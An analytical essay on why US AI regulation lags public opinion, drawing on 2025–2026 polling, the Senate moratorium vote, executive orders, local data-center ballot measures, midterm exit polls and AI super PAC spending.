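In November 2026, voters in dozens of American communities restricted data centers through local ballot measures, usually by large margins. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law, although majorities in polls had favored stricter regulation since at least April 2025.

Gaps between public opinion and law are common. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and law on 39 policies across the US states and found that the law matched what the majority wanted only about half the time.

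One reason is that politicians gain votes by pleasing people who will change their vote over an issue, not everyone with an opinion on it. Suppose 75% of a state's voters want a rule on AI and 15% oppose it. The rule might decide the vote of 4% of its supporters and 20% of its opponents, perhaps because the opponents' businesses depend on AI. Those supporters and opponents would each make up 3% of the state's voters, so a senator who backed the rule would gain no votes overall.

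### How AI ranks among voters' priorities

Navigator Research measures issue priority by asking respondents to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. With about 1,000 people in each poll and the usual design effect of 1.67, the margin of error for the 14-point rise is about ±4 points, so the rise is too large for sampling error to explain.

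By October, AI ranked about as high as crime and taxes, but far below the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%).

Fewer people choose AI as a priority when they can pick fewer issues. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, and only 6% put AI in their top two (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the same poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Since 25% of all voters held this view without ranking AI among their top issues, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, hardly more than the 6% of all voters. Some of the others who expected extinction may not really believe the answer they gave, or may think politicians can't do anything about the danger.

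People who give AI a high priority don't all want the same thing. Some may want the government to help American companies compete with China, for example. The share who would rank a right to a human among their top issues is probably much smaller than any of these figures.

Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates before an issue can affect their choice. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that many people in Navigator's September poll trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers.

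### The federal record

In 2025, a provision in President Trump's spending and tax bill would have set a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1.

The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium matched public opinion. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of Americans in an April 2025 poll agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. But senators had other reasons to oppose the moratorium. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors had come out against it, and they were defending their own power to make laws. The margin also exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for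 the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

Supporters of the moratorium tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill later that year, and failed again. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do that. The Justice Department later joined xAI's suit against Colorado.

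Trump signed another executive order on June 2, 2026, asking AI developers to submit their models voluntarily for a federal review of security risks, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June poll preferred a mandatory review, so the order gave them a weaker version of what they wanted. The order also has little bearing on a right to a human, because a model can pass a security review and still wrongly reject someone's benefits claim.

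Trump's statements in November left room for voluntary rules like these. Early in the month, Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The two statements are compatible if "guardrails" means measures like the June order.

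Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and a bill that Trump vetoed would need two-thirds of both houses, so a majority of voters could elect a majority in Congress that agreed with them about AI and still not get a law.

### Ballot measures on data centers

Local voters don't face those obstacles when they can decide a question themselves. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 local measures on data centers in ten states on November 3, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the elections website Ballotpedia counted 41 measures and 40 such wins. In both counts, the only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota.

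The results depended on what kind of measure voters were deciding:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

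(The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for large data centers that seek tax breaks. It passed with 87%.)

Data centers usually reach the ballot where residents have organized against them, so the places that voted on them were not typical of the country. National polls still suggest that opposition is widespread. In exit polls by both NBC News and CBS News, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community.

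The procedural rules did much worse than the rest, though the average is 57% without Harwood. Voters may have been less sure what these rules would do. A right to human review is also a procedure, but patients can probably picture a doctor more easily than residents can picture the effects of a zoning rule.

Votes against data centers are only weak evidence of demand for rules on how organizations use AI. When the polling firm TrueDot.ai asked voters what worried them about data centers, higher electricity bills came first with 23%. Harms from AI got 15%, the same as strain on the power grid. Lundry concludes that voters were mostly reacting to the cost of living, and a data center was a part of the problem they could vote against.

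AI itself was probably a factor too. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, AI safeguards made data centers more acceptable to voters, even though the safeguards included no promise of lower electricity bills.

### Whether AI changed votes for candidates

In NBC's exit poll, voters could rate any number of issues as a crucial or major factor in their vote, so the poll is weak evidence that AI had a large effect on the congressional elections. Lundry reports that 56% gave AI and data centers this rating, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major.

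TrueDot tested how much this kind of question inflates the result. It surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked only those who said yes how much they had. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

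The 24-point gap has a margin of error of about ±5.5 points with a design effect of 1.67, so it is not due to chance. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in making data centers look unimportant to voters, but random assignment makes this comparison fairly convincing. NBC seems to have asked directly how much the issue mattered, so its 56% probably overstates the share of votes that AI and data centers influenced.

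When people had to name a single issue, very few chose AI or data centers:

| Poll | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country: AI data centers | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Most important issue in their vote: data centers | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote: AI | 1% |

These figures probably understate AI's influence, because an issue can affect a vote without being the main reason for it. The libertarian magazine Reason also points out that 3% is more than data centers would have received in 2024. Its article *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that some of the anger about prices was anger about data centers, because voters blame them for higher electricity bills.

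The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves only about three in ten for all other issues.

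Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst suggested that Republicans' ties to the AI industry contributed to their defeat. This is plausible, but opponents of data centers may have voted Democratic for other reasons. CBS News (2026) found that voters who thought the economy was bad also favored Democrats. Although 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, Republicans still voted mostly for their own party.

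The results for individual candidates are no clearer. Democrats who strongly opposed data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Campaigns choose their advertising to suit the race, so this comparison can't show whether the ads helped or hurt. Where both candidates had turned against data centers, the issue also gave voters little reason to prefer either.

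### What the industry's money bought

Much of the AI-related election spending came from two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national policy that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

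The largest contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation.

The networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Among competitive November races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

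The national swing toward Democrats explains the November losses of candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups better than voters' views on AI regulation do. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that these candidates had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. All nine were Republicans, and one of them, in Alabama, had received $960,000 of primary support from Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards. About two-thirds of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups rather than AI groups, including more than $64 million in Ohio's Senate race.

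### Laws that followed public demand, and laws with other causes

A law can match public opinion without being a response to it. The local data center measures are the clearest cases of public demand becoming law because voters decided them directly, except for the advisory votes, which aren't binding. Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by ballot initiative in June and is believed to be the first city to do so. Opponents of data centers have had less success with statewide bans, according to the Miami Herald.

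California's consumer rules on automated decisions also began with a public vote. In 2020, 56% of voters approved a privacy initiative that required the state to write them. But the initiative covered many aspects of privacy, and the vote came two years before ChatGPT, so few people can have voted for it because of AI. The state didn't finish the rules until 2025, which gave business groups time to argue for a narrower version.

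Unions were an important force behind SB 947, California's law on firing and disciplining workers. The state's labor federation sponsored the 2025 version that the governor vetoed. Most people might well support the law, but unions had the staff and the motive to bring it back after the veto. A group with a comparable interest is harder to identify for other parts of a right to a human, such as reaching a person at a benefits office.

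National security seems to have influenced Trump's June order more than public opinion did. It is harder to tell how much public opinion influenced the Senate's vote on the moratorium, because the interests of state officials favored the same outcome.

### Two readings of the gap

Some observers think organized interests are blocking what voters want. The costs of regulation fall on a few companies, while its benefits are spread over the whole public. Suppose a right to a human would cost ten large companies $100 million a year each and be worth $10 a year to each of 260 million adults. The public would gain $2.6 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion. But each company would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would call their senator over $10.

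Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, told a Newsweek event that AI companies say they accept regulation but don't want much of it, and that they support both parties to keep it limited, Mills reports.

Super PACs may influence Congress even if they rarely change election results, because members who fear an expensive campaign against them may avoid offending the industry. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) writes that the main cryptocurrency network built its fearsome record partly by backing candidates who were already expected to win. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks also put most of their general election money into safe seats.

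The record so far doesn't fit this reading perfectly. The industry lost the moratorium vote overwhelmingly, and its super PACs were divided over how much regulation to support. In the Bores race, the network that wants stronger safeguards spent nearly twice as much as its rival. But campaign spending is only the most visible form of influence. Lobbyists can also weaken a bill or keep it from reaching a vote, which leaves much less evidence.

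The other reading is that voters' support for regulation is broad but weakly held. The best evidence for this is that voters give AI low priority compared with other issues. The Annenberg surveys also support it, as an estimated 27% of people changed their answer about AI regulation within a few months. If few voters would punish a senator for ignoring the issue, the senator could choose to work on something else even without pressure from lobbyists.

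People can still care about AI regulation when it is a low priority for them. Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI drove only 1% of votes, also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. People who are struggling to pay for food may want strict rules for AI without basing their vote on it.

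Lax and Phillips's results offer some support for the second reading. The attention an issue received was one of the strongest influences on whether state law matched majority opinion. Interest groups had less effect on how many laws were mismatched than on whether those laws were more liberal or more conservative than the public wanted. However, none of the 39 policies concerned AI, and interest groups may have more power over a technical subject that few voters follow.

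Both readings can be true, because lobbying is easiest when voters aren't paying attention. If so, AI companies will find it harder to block rules as AI becomes a higher priority for voters. Jain argues that this could happen quickly once people feel the harm in their own lives, and compares it to the reaction against Republicans after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

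AI's priority nearly doubled in Navigator's polls between August and October, which might be the start of such a change. But those months included both alarming news about AI systems and an election campaign full of arguments about data centers. If the campaign caused most of the rise, AI's priority could fall again now that the election is over.
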